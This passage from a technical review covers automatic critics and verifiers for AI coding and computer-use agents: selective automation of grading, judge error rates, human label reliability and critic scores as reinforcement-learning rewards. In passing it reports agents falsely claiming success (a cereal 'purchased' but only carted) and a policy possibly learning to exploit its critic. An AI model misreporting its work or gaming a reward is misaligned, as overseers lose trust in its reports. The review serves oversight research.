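More specific advice may also backfire. SWE-PRM, a system from 2025, has a strong model check a coding agent's work against a list of common errors and suggest corrections. Wang, Lyu and colleagues rebuilt it with Claude Sonnet 4 as the adviser. Their version raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. With the stronger agent, 24 failures became successes and 40 successes became failures. Neither the rise nor the drop in success rate is quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.060 for the drop), so the harm is plausible but not established.

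Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics to guide agents during a run. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the run and checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem. It then gives one or two sentences of general guidance, without commands or code. After step 100 of 150, it is also instructed to recommend submitting any useful work.

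In the first stage of training, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. An LLM judge found 67% of the teacher's critiques both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student's. In the second stage, the 4-billion-parameter critic wrote ten critiques at each point, a judge picked the best and worst, and training made the better one more likely.

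In one run, an agent kept using a text-replacement command that inserted another copy of the same method into a Django file each time. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to rewrite the file another way, and the agent solved the task. The table gives the best trained critic for each agent on SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent's model | Solved alone | Solved with critic | Runs submitted alone | Runs submitted with critic |
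|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 14.4% | 74.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 26.2% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 14.8% | 58.4% | 99.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 37.6% | 36.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 34.8% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 29.4% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

The gains range from 5.6 to 16.0 points and are all statistically significant, though choosing the best critic and frequency for each agent after the test makes them look somewhat larger. For GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B, part of the gain probably came from getting the agent to submit its work, which a fixed reminder might also have achieved. More frequent submission can't explain much of the gain for GPT-OSS-120B or o3-mini, which already submitted their work in nearly every run.

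The critic can also save more than it costs by shortening runs. With the 8-billion-parameter critic, Qwen3-Next-80B's total cost fell from $0.08 to $0.03 per task. Evidence that the advice transfers beyond Python is weaker. On 300 tasks in nine other languages, the critic raised each of two agents' scores by 2.0 points, or six tasks. The paper's introduction gives gains of 2.6 to 3.6 points on seven languages, which conflicts with its results table and may come from an earlier draft.

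Gandhi and colleagues kept the critic's advice general because a critic that writes code may end up doing the agent's job. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose to 40.6% when Claude Opus 4.6 could give it detailed instructions, compared with 26.8% when Opus gave general advice. But in 23 of the 50 runs they examined, the agent had copied more than 30% of its final patch from the critic. A small critic can't write fixes as good as Opus's, and training it on detailed critiques gave results 0.6 and 1.2 points worse than training it on general ones for the two agents tested.

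None of the six agents solved more than 22% of the tasks alone, so the critic had few successes to disrupt. With a stronger agent, Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-PRM rescued 14% of failures but broke 12% of successes. At those rates, it would have helped only if the agent failed more than about 46% of the time, and the agent failed 33% of the time. A critic trained by Gandhi and colleagues' method may give better advice than SWE-PRM, but they haven't tested it on an agent that strong.

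## Measuring how far a critic can be trusted

A developer who wants people to read fewer runs needs to know how many the critic can grade alone before its mistakes become too common. AUC doesn't measure this. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) set a limit on the error rate and find the largest share of grading that a critic can take over from people without exceeding it.

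### Two thresholds, with people in between

The method uses two thresholds. It automatically rejects runs that score at or below the lower one, approves runs that score at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. The error rate for rejections is the share of rejected runs that had succeeded, and the error rate for approvals is the share of approved runs that had failed. The developer chooses an error budget, such as 10%, and the method automates as many decisions as it can while keeping the error within that budget with 95% confidence.

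The budget limits the share of automatic decisions that are wrong, so a critic can stay within it and still reject a large share of the successful runs. Suppose 260 of 1,000 runs succeed and the critic rejects 585 runs, 10% of them wrongly. The critic has stayed within its budget but rejected about 58 successful runs, more than a fifth of all successes.

### Why ten attempts are not ten tests

Agents usually make several attempts at each task, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the developer counts each attempt as separate evidence, the critic looks safer than it is.

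Suppose a critic rejects 200 runs, ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and ten of the rejected runs had succeeded, so 5% of its rejections were wrong. If the runs were independent, a standard calculation would put the true error rate below about 8% with 95% confidence, within a 10% limit. But suppose all ten mistakes come from one task, which the agent solved every time in a way the critic didn't recognise. The developer then has one bad task out of 20, and the same calculation allows a true rate as high as 22%.

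If each task has a 5% chance of being like that, 7.5% of 20-task batches will contain three or more, for an error rate of at least 15%. With 200 independent runs per batch, the error rate would exceed 10% in only about one batch in 900.

Gan and colleagues therefore resample whole tasks. To set the rejection threshold, the software does the following:

1. Take 40 candidate thresholds, spread evenly across the ranked scores.
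2. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original collection. Each task brings all its attempts with it, so some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the error among the runs that each threshold would reject, and repeat the draw hundreds of times.
4. Keep a threshold only if its error stays within the budget in 99.875% of the draws. The usual 5% allowance is divided by 40 because each extra candidate is another chance to pass by luck.
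5. Use the surviving threshold that rejects the most runs.

### The audit

The ordinary calculation, which treats runs as independent, failed most clearly on 512 runs of 32 simple web tasks. With a 20% error budget, it allowed the critic to decide 98% of the runs. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks 3,000 times, the error exceeded this budget in 17.5% of the resamples, when the rate was supposed to be 5%. With a 10% budget, the error exceeded the budget in 6.9% of the resamples.

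The 17.5% has more to do with the tasks than with the critic. Only 16% of the runs in this collection succeeded, so a rule that rejected everything would have met the 20% budget on average. If the few runs left over were all successes, the error among the rejected ones was about 14%. To see how much that could vary, the paper's formula converts correlated runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

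effective runs = runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 16 and ρ = 0.80, the 512 runs are equivalent to about 39 independent runs. An error rate measured on that many independent runs has a standard error of almost six percentage points. An error of 14% should therefore rise above 20% in roughly one resample in six, which is about what the audit found.

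On the other collections, the ordinary calculation's guarantee failed in at most 3.2% of resamples, which is within the allowed rate. The guarantee also held in simulations with a known true error rate. The evidence against the calculation therefore comes mainly from one collection, which has many attempts at few tasks, but this is a common way to test agents.

The task-based method passes the same audit almost by design, because it uses resampled tasks to choose its threshold. Simulations are better evidence. On collections of 20 to 500 tasks, the method exceeded its error budget in at most 1% of trials. When thresholds set on one group of tasks were checked on another, with a 10% budget, the actual error was 2.7% on web tasks and 1.2% on tool use. There is no mathematical proof that the method works with so few tasks. Methods with such a proof were too strict to allow any automatic decisions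 on any of the seven collections.

### A small critic against general models

Gan and colleagues trained a critic with 4 billion parameters that reads a run and answers SUCCESS or FAIL in one token. They compared it with general-purpose models that could reason in writing before giving a probability. The web runs come from AgentRewardBench, a set labelled by experts, and the tool-use runs from τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. The table gives the share of runs each model could reject automatically with a 10% error budget:

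| Model | Web AUC | Web runs rejected | Tool-use AUC | Tool-use runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained critic, 4 billion parameters | 0.922 | 58.5% | 0.903 | 29.7% |
| The same model before training | 0.897 | 51.0% | 0.798 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.929 | 70.4% | 0.794 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.905 | 49.7% | 0.847 | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly the best on the web runs, but it cost about 100 times as much per decision as the critic. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, could not take over any of the web grading at this budget.

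The critic's advantage on tool use probably comes from training on the same benchmark. It was trained on 2,600 labelled runs of other τ²-bench tasks, while the general models had no such training. For a version trained on every collection except τ²-bench, the AUC fell to 0.794, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that version could take over only 4.5% of the grading. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 5 is also unreliable, because that model returned a usable answer for only 741 of the 1,280 tool-use runs and the researchers left out the rest.

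Most of the critic's improvement came from ordinary supervised training. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which penalised the critic more for rejecting successful runs than for accepting failed ones, led it to judge about five more runs correctly in each test set. That is too few to matter, especially since each version was trained only once.

A developer can also expect less than the headline coverage, because only the separate calibration tasks are available when deciding how much to automate. On those tasks, the method allowed the critic to reject 15.0% of tool-use runs and 53.7% of web runs. The paper's main table lists 58.5% for web runs, with thresholds attributed to the calibration tasks, but an appendix gives the same figure as the result of applying the method to the test runs themselves.

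Recalibrating the scores would not help the models with zero coverage. The method uses only the order of the scores, so any adjustment that preserves the order gives the same coverage. A poorly calibrated critic can therefore still achieve high coverage.

### Rejecting failures is easier than approving successes

All the coverage in the table comes from rejecting runs. With a 10% budget, no critic could approve runs automatically on any collection. With a 20% budget, the only success was one critic that could approve 27% of the tool-use runs. The method therefore saves people from reading failed runs, but they still have to check nearly everything the developer wants to use. It also gives no guarantee for the accept rule described earlier, which submits a patch because its score is high.

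Low success rates are part of the reason. Only 26% of the web runs succeeded, so even a small share of overrated failures would fill a large part of the approved group. The opposite problem will appear as agents improve. If at most 10% of the rejected runs can be successes, at least 90% must be failures, so

share rejected ≤ failure rate / 0.9

The limit is 82% for the web runs, 74% of which failed. Even with a perfect critic, it is 11% for an agent that fails on only 10% of tasks. Developers of strong agents would need reliable automatic approval to save much work, and these critics can't provide it.

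### Coding outcomes that the critic could not see

The small critic failed on coding. On 899 runs of SWE-rebench tasks, its AUC was 0.53 before training, 0.65 after supervised training, and 0.53 again after reinforcement learning. It could not take over any of the grading. A second collection of coding runs gave similar results. Gan and colleagues attribute this to the hidden tests, which decide the outcome but never appear in the run, and conclude that the limit is a property of the domain.

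*SWE-RM* gives a reason to doubt this, because hidden tests also decide the outcomes of its runs and its AUC was 0.75 to 0.78. The table compares four critics of coding agents, including the version that Wang and colleagues trained only on benchmark runs. The first critic's number of training runs is an estimate from the size of its test set:

| Critic | Parameters | Longest input | Training runs | AUC on coding runs |
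|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | 4 billion | 5,120 tokens in training | about 2,400 | 0.53–0.65 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 billion | 64K tokens | 4,238 | 0.59 |
| SWE-Gym | 32 billion | 32K tokens | 2,636 | 0.72–0.78 |
| SWE-RM | 30 billion, 3 billion per token | 256K tokens | about 100,000 | 0.75–0.78 |

The amount of training data probably isn't the main cause, because SWE-Gym's critic did far better than Gan and colleagues' after training on about the same number of runs.

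The short input is a more likely cause. The software cut the middle out of long runs, where an agent usually makes and tests its changes. Only one in eight of Qwen3-Coder-Max's runs in the SWE-RM experiments fit in 32K tokens, so a 5,120-token excerpt would have held less than a sixth of most runs. SWE-RM also receives the final patch separately at the end of its input. But Wang and colleagues' critic could read 64K tokens and still scored only 0.59, so a longer input alone may not be enough.

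Model size could explain the results in all four rows, since both small critics did badly and both large ones did better. SWE-RM uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, so the large critics' advantage may come more from the information about software stored in the model than from the amount of computation per token. Wang and colleagues' critic also had a harder test, because it judged stronger agents.

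Faulty tests could also explain some of the difference, but not all of it. If successes and failures are about equally common and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, an AUC of A falls to A × (1 − 2e) + e. For label errors alone to lower the AUC from 0.77 to 0.60, about three in ten labels would have to be wrong.

The most likely causes are therefore the model's size and the text missing from its input. Training the same small model with a longer input, and a large model with a shorter one, would show how much each contributes.

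Even a larger critic would lack some information, such as the function name that the hidden Pylint tests require. An AUC of 0.77 may also be too low to replace people. On tool use, the untrained model could not take over any grading at a 10% budget, even though its AUC was 0.798.

### Checking what the agent left behind

Other outcomes don't appear in the record of the run but can still be checked. For example, an agent that edits a document may show the new text on screen without having saved it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompted verifier for agents that operate computers. After the run, the verifier inspects the machine, for example by taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying a database. Like Agent-as-a-Verifier, it checks each requirement and doesn't rely on the agent's claim of success. It can also decline to give a verdict.

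On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, a model that judged only the recorded run approved 15.4% of failed runs, while VeriCUA approved 7.7%. On OSWorld, which uses desktop tasks, the rates were 27.9% and 13.9%. VeriCUA gave a verdict on about four runs in five. Those verdicts were right 95% of the time on AndroidWorld and 89% of the time on OSWorld.

The scoring counts an undecided run as a failure, which automatically lowers the rate of false approvals. Rejecting more runs can't explain the AndroidWorld result, though, because VeriCUA also approved more of the successful ones, 87.9% compared with 69.7%. On OSWorld it approved slightly fewer of them. This approach needs access to the machine, and it can't detect a requirement that exists only in a hidden test.

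### How automatic judges go wrong

Gan and colleagues took their web runs from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing automatic judges. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. None of the 12 LLM judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge approved had failed.

The judges often accepted an agent's mistaken account of its own run. One agent was supposed to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box but only added it to the cart, and the judge marked the run as successful on the grounds that the agent had purchased it. Another agent opened the second product in the first row instead of the second row and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description. Giving a judge more information did not reliably help. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, adding the page's structure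 to the final screenshot lowered precision from 64.5% to 62.1%.

The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had higher precision, at 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One rule rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer judges do better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifier that uses GPT-5.2 and matches each requirement with the screenshots most relevant to it. On a set labelled by outside annotators, it approved 8% of the failed runs, compared with 26% for an older method using the same model, but it rejected 31% of the successful runs. On the researchers' own set, it approved 1% of the failed runs, which is probably optimistic because they had used that set to develop the verifier.

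A correct verdict can also rest on a bad reason. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 1,131 criticisms that LLM judges had made of single steps in customer-service and data-science runs. They found 49% fully correct. In another 26%, the judge had found a real error but explained it badly, and in the remaining 25% there was no error. At low reasoning effort, 41% of gpt-oss-120B's criticisms were false alarms, compared with 16% at high effort. Annotators checked only the steps that a judge had flagged, so the data don't measure how many errors the judges missed.

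Some of a critic's errors come from things unrelated to the task, such as the order in which it sees two answers. In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a small Qwen model compared good answers with deliberately damaged copies. When KC swapped the order of the answers, the verdict stayed the same for only 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili pairs. The test used just ten original answers per language, and none was an agent run. A critic that scores one run at a time can't be affected by this order, but it may give longer runs higher scores. *BabelJudge* also defines nine ways to damage an agent run, such as changing an argument in a tool call or repeating steps, but reports no results for them. A developer could apply these edits to successful runs and check that the critic's score falls.

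### How reliable the human labels are

All these error rates are accurate only if the human labels are right. In AgentRewardBench, two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the runs they both labelled, but those runs came from one agent on one benchmark. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench runs that annotators had marked as successes and, using their own stricter guidelines, considered eight of them failures. Because the sample is small, the true share of such runs that would fail under those guidelines could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 45%.

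Outside annotators who labelled 106 new web runs for Rosset and colleagues agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.57). After seeing the automatic verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some had probably missed a fault that the verifier found, but others may have deferred to it. Developers should therefore collect human labels before showing annotators the critic's score.

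Coding runs may be even harder to label. *AgentLens* (2026) describes informal trials in which people seemed to agree with one another no better than with an LLM judge. Labelling is also slow. Annotators for Counsel spent 20 to 30 minutes on each run, though the judges had already marked the suspicious steps. Gan and colleagues assume six minutes per run when they estimate that their critic would save 59 hours of review per thousand web runs.

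Datasets for testing judges can also contain repeated attempts at the same tasks. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) tests judges on 203 runs from only 14 tasks. If outcomes within a task are strongly correlated, a difference of a few points between two judges may be weak evidence of how they would compare on new tasks.

### What to log and when to recheck

An operator who lets a critic decide anything automatically should record, for every run:

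- the task, and an identifier that links all attempts at it
- the versions of the policy, the scaffold and the critic
- the score, the thresholds in force and the decision
- how much of the run the software cut before the critic read it
- the eventual outcome, and whether it came from a test, a merge or a person

The operator should also have people review a random sample of automatic decisions. To check a rejection threshold already in use, they can review one rejected run from each of 29 randomly chosen tasks. If none turns out to be a success, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. Reaching the same conclusion with one success in the sample requires 46 tasks, and with two, 61. The operator should choose the sample size beforehand, because adding tasks until the result looks good weakens the test. At half an hour per run, reviewing 29 runs takes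 about two working days.

Checking a small sample of runs can rule out a badly broken critic, but not a modest decline in how often it agrees with people. *ANCHOR* (2026) had people check 100 runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces. The checkers agreed with the automatic verifier on 87 runs, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from 79.0% to 92.2%. A sample of this size could easily miss a fall from 90% to 85%.

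A new policy requires rechecking the critic's threshold, even if the policy is better. Suppose 26% of runs succeed and 2.7% of rejected runs are successes, as on the web tasks, and a new policy then raises the success rate to 60%. If the critic scores successes and failures exactly as before, the odds that a rejected run is a success increase by a factor of about 4.3. The share of rejected runs that are successes then rises from 2.7% to 10.6%, which exceeds a 10% error budget even though the critic is no worse.

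The critic's accuracy may also differ on the new policy. On the WebArena benchmark, the GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench overestimated GPT-4o's success rate by 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19, enough to rank the weaker agent first. *Counsel* shows a similar effect on customer-service runs. When gpt-oss-120B judged with high reasoning effort, 11% of its criticisms of one agent were false alarms, compared with 24% for another. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines this problem using 35 agents that share a scaffold but run on different models. An operator can check for it on a smaller scale by running the old and new policies on the same tasks and comparing the critic's errors on each. If the critic's scores are also the training reward, the policy keeps changing, so the operator needs to repeat the check during training.

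New kinds of task need fresh labels, because it is hard to predict whether a critic will transfer to them. Gan and colleagues' critic could take over 56.0% of web grading without training on web runs, but only 4.5% of tool-use grading without training on tool-use runs. They also tried adapting a critic to web tasks by retraining it on its own confident rejections, labelled as failures. One round raised coverage slightly, from 57.5% to 58.5%, but a second lowered it to 46.5%, even though only 2.4% of the new labels were wrong. The new examples were all failures, and most were obvious. An operator who retrains this way should keep a set of human-labelled tasks out of the training data and measure coverage on it after every round.

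## Using critic scores to train the agent

Reinforcement learning can use a critic's scores to change the agent itself, which the uses described so far leave unchanged. The agent attempts training tasks, each run gets a reward, and an update to the model's weights makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from tests, a critic or both.

### How a score becomes an update

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy attempt each task several times and compares the runs in this group with one another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, give the formula that turns each run's reward into an advantage:

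advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For each token the agent wrote, the training software computes the small change to the weights that would make that token more likely, then applies it in proportion to the advantage. A negative advantage reverses the change, making the token less likely. Every token in a run gets the same advantage, so training also discourages the sensible steps in a failed run.

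Suppose the four invented runs from the opening section are attempts at the same task. The table gives their advantages under three kinds of reward. The last column uses SWE-RM's mixed reward, explained below, which combines test results with the critic's score.

| Run | Outcome | Critic's score | Tests alone | Critic alone | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.18 | +1.17 |
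| B | failure | 0.7 | −1.00 | +0.39 | −0.59 |
| C | success | 0.6 | +1.00 | 0.00 | +0.73 |
| D | failure | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.57 | −1.32 |

The critic's scores average 0.6 and have a standard deviation of 0.255, so A's advantage with the critic alone is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.255, or 1.18. Training on these scores alone would reinforce B, a failed run that the critic overrated, and would give C, a successful run, an advantage of zero because its score equals the average.

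### When every run passes or every run fails

Tests do better than the critic in this example, but they provide no signal when all runs in a group have the same outcome. Every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 runs contain no success. If it solves a task 90% of the time, 19% of the groups contain no failure. Some training methods discard such groups after the developer has paid for the runs.

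A graded score can distinguish between runs with the same test result. Suppose four failed runs score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the top run found the right function and missed only an edge case, the agent can learn from a task it can't yet solve.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. Scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same four advantages, so a critic that can hardly distinguish between the runs affects training as strongly as one that clearly separates them.

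In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested graded rewards on medical and scientific questions. An LLM judge graded each answer on every item of a rubric, using either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings left fewer groups of answers with identical rewards in seven of eight settings. With the stronger of two judges, ratings agreed less often with the reference labels in all four settings tested, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. A finer reward can apparently make up for some loss of accuracy, although most of the gains were small and the policies wrote single answers instead of working through a task with tools.

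### SWE-RM's mixed reward

*SWE-RM* combines the critic's score with the test result:

| Result of the run | Reward | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 1 + score | 1 to 2 |
| Finished, but tests fail | score | 0 to 1 |
| Unfinished | score − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

A failed run can't get a higher reward than a passing one, however high the critic scores it. In the four-run example, B now has a negative advantage and C a positive one. The penalty for unfinished runs doesn't always put them below finished failures. An unfinished run with a critic score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.4, more than a finished failure with a score of 0.3 gets.

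*SWE-Master* (2026) reports that, early in reinforcement learning, its coding agent sometimes kept writing and revising tests without submitting a patch. These runs earned no reward despite partial progress, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. The SWE-Master team then made sure every run ended with a submission and adjusted the reward according to why the run had stopped.

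The mixed reward keeps passing runs ranked above failing ones, but it can still discourage a correct run. If all four runs pass and score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the last has an advantage of −1.73. With a reward based only on tests, its advantage would be zero. This difference is useful if the low score reflects a real weakness that the tests missed, but harmful if the critic is wrong.

Faulty tests also limit what the critic can correct. If a test wrongly rejects a good patch, that run still ranks below every run that passed. The critic can help only when the test rejects every run in the group, because the critic's scores then decide the order. Even then, the critic may have learned the same mistake from its training labels.

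Tao, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) use a similar design for mathematics in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. They found that simply blending a reward model's scores with an answer checker's verdicts tended to make training unstable. Their method, HERO, keeps the scores within a narrow band around 0 for answers the checker rejects and another around 1 for answers it accepts. On problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 66.3% with HERO, 57.1% with the checker alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. SWE-RM's bands are much wider, so its critic has more influence within a group that contains both passes and failures.

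### What the mixed reward achieved

In the SWE-RM experiments, the trained policy had 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. It made 16 attempts at each training task, with up to 100 steps per attempt. The tasks came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, excluding those that were too easy or too hard. This filter should leave fewer tasks on which all 16 attempts get the same test result, so the benefit of a graded score might be larger without it. The training method was a variant of GRPO with the same formula for advantages.

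After training, the policy made one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task. It solved 54.8% with the mixed reward and 51.8% with tests alone, a difference of 15 tasks. The critic alone led to faster progress at first but a weaker result later. The researchers also tested the trained policies on four other benchmarks:

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
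|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Critic alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| "Poorly calibrated" critic alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

A lead of three points on SWE-bench Verified could be luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) evaluated several coding agents ten times each on the benchmark. Results varied even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's output. Their agent closest in ability to SWE-RM's policies solved about 64% of tasks, with a standard deviation across runs of 1.1 or 1.6 points depending on the temperature. The difference between two single evaluations then has a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.3 points, so two equally good agents would differ by three points or more in 5–18% of comparisons.

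The mixed reward also leads on all four other benchmarks, so luck in the evaluation is a less likely explanation. But some of the margins are very small. The Terminal-Bench percentages fit a set of 80 tasks, which would mean the agent trained with the mixed reward solved only two more tasks than the one trained with tests alone. The results also appear to come from one training run per reward, and a lucky training run would raise the scores on every benchmark. The mixed reward is probably better than tests alone, but how much better is uncertain.

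For a developer whose tasks lack tests, the second row of the table may matter more. On these four benchmarks, the policy trained on the critic alone did about as well as the one trained on tests alone. However, all the training tasks came from collections with tests, similar to those the critic's own training data came from, so the experiment doesn't show how well the critic would work for training on the kinds of tasks that tests can't grade.

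The SWE-RM researchers say the critic alone fell behind later in training because its scores were inaccurate. The policy's failures may also become harder to recognise as it improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The policy may also have learned to exploit the critic (see the next section).

### Equal selection gains, different training results

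Two early versions of the critic improved best-of-K selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 points for critic A and 4.5 for critic B. But when their scores served as rewards, the policy improved steadily with A, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Selection depends only on which run gets the highest score, but training uses the scores of all 16. A critic could give a good run the highest score and still score most of the others inaccurately. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, and it means that selection gain alone isn't enough to justify using a critic for training.

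SWE-RM attributes the difference to AUC, which measures ranking, and calibration. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. But the two critics also had different training data, as described earlier, so the comparison can't separate the effects of ranking and calibration from each other or from other effects of the data.

The comparison with the "poorly calibrated" critic in the table above is even less controlled. That critic learned from only 5,000 runs, about a twentieth as many as SWE-RM. All of them were by Claude on SWE-rebench tasks, with two failures for every success. Its AUC was also lower. The low scores show that a generally worse critic trains agents less well, but not that calibration was the reason.

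B's collapse was also worse than its AUC of 0.669 would suggest if its mistakes were random. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they describe, a model reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so this tolerance varies. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), randomly reversing 30% of both passes and failures, rather than 5%, lowered the best average test reward only from 0.892 to 0.869. B's errors probably followed a pattern that kept pushing the policy in the same wrong direction.

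### Does calibration make the update unbiased?

An appendix to *SWE-RM* gives a theoretical reason to care about calibration. Let c be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, let r be the critic's score, and let ∇log π be the change in the weights that would make the run more likely. If the critic is calibrated, a share r of the runs with score r succeed. The appendix concludes that

average of r × ∇log π = average of c × ∇log π

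so that training on the scores gives the same update, on average, as training on the true outcomes.

Even a perfectly calibrated critic can be a poor training reward, because it can give the same score to runs with different behaviour and different success rates. Suppose an agent reproduces the bug before editing in half its runs and starts editing at once in the other half. It succeeds in 80% of the runs where it reproduces the bug and 40% of the others, or 60% overall. A critic that gives every run a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but training on its scores wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, since every run gets the same reward. Training on true outcomes would make the agent reproduce bugs more often.

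The difference between a score and the true outcome has two parts:

r − c = (r − success rate at that score) + (success rate at that score − c)

Calibration removes only the first part. The appendix's formula for the bias omits the second part, which is the difference between individual runs that share a score. For the critic that always outputs 0.6, that difference contains everything the agent could have learned.

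Adding a high AUC doesn't solve the problem. The imaginary critic that scored runs only by the difficulty of their task had an AUC of 0.90 and was perfectly calibrated. It would still teach nothing, because all the runs in a group get the same score. A developer should therefore measure how well a critic separates runs of the same task. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives such a measure for pass-or-fail rewards with random errors. The average advantage of good runs exceeds that of bad runs by

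(share of good runs accepted − share of bad runs accepted) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the numerator is negative, training makes the agent worse. For graded scores, the average scores of good and bad runs replace the two shares. In the four-run example, the gap is 1.18 with the critic alone, 1.91 with the mixed reward and 2.00 with tests alone.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related result for a simpler form of policy-gradient training. Even with a reward model that ranks every output correctly, training can be extremely slow if the scores for the policy's likely outputs are nearly equal. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's outputs and closely spaced scores to another's, so a critic that worked well for training one agent may work poorly for the next.

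*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proves that, in an idealised setting, the bias from a pass-or-fail verifier is at most the share of the policy's actions it misjudges, multiplied by the largest possible size of ∇log π. A low bound therefore depends on the verifier being right about individual actions, which is a stricter condition than calibration.

A critic doesn't always need to be well calibrated. When it supplies the whole reward, halving all four scores from the opening section leaves every advantage unchanged, even though it doubles the calibration error. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the advantages either. Calibration matters more in the mixed reward, where halving the scores reduces their influence relative to the fixed bonus for passing the tests.

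### Does miscalibration always add variance?

The appendix also claims that miscalibration always makes the updates more variable, and so makes training less stable. It writes the contribution of a run as g = g* − δ, where g* uses the true success rate at that score and δ is the part due to miscalibration. The variance is then

Var(g) = Var(g*) + Var(δ) − 2 Cov(g*, δ)

The appendix's claim that Var(g) can never be smaller than Var(g*) is false. The derivation has a plus sign before the covariance, apparently by mistake, and Var(g) is in fact smaller whenever twice the covariance exceeds Var(δ). For example, if a critic halves every true success rate, δ is half of g*, and Var(g) is (1 + ¼ − 1) × Var(g*), a quarter of what it would be with calibrated scores. This isn't an improvement, since the useful signal is halved too.

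A direct experiment would be to distort SWE-RM's scores without changing their order, then train a policy with the distorted scores. If training still went well, the earlier collapse would have had more to do with poor ranking than with poor calibration. The distortion would have to be uneven, because scaling or shifting all the scores doesn't change the advantages.

### Ending predictable runs during training

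A critic can also reduce the computation needed for training by ending runs early. As with benchmark runs, nobody needs the finished work, so false alarms do less harm. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) introduces a small critic for this purpose, called Precog-RM. When Precog-RM predicts a run's outcome with enough confidence, the software stops the run and uses the prediction as the reward.

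Precog-RM predicts outcomes by comparing a run with earlier runs of the same task:

1. A text encoder turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers.
2. A small trained network combines these into one point for the whole run so far.
3. The software averages the points of earlier successful runs of the task, and does the same for failed runs.
4. The closer the new run is to the average success, relative to the average failure, the higher its predicted chance of success.

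If a run is a distance of 1.0 from the average success and 2.5 from the average failure, its predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(1.0 − 2.5)), or 82%. With a threshold of 80%, the software would stop the run and count it as a success. It would count a run as a failure if the chance fell below 20%.

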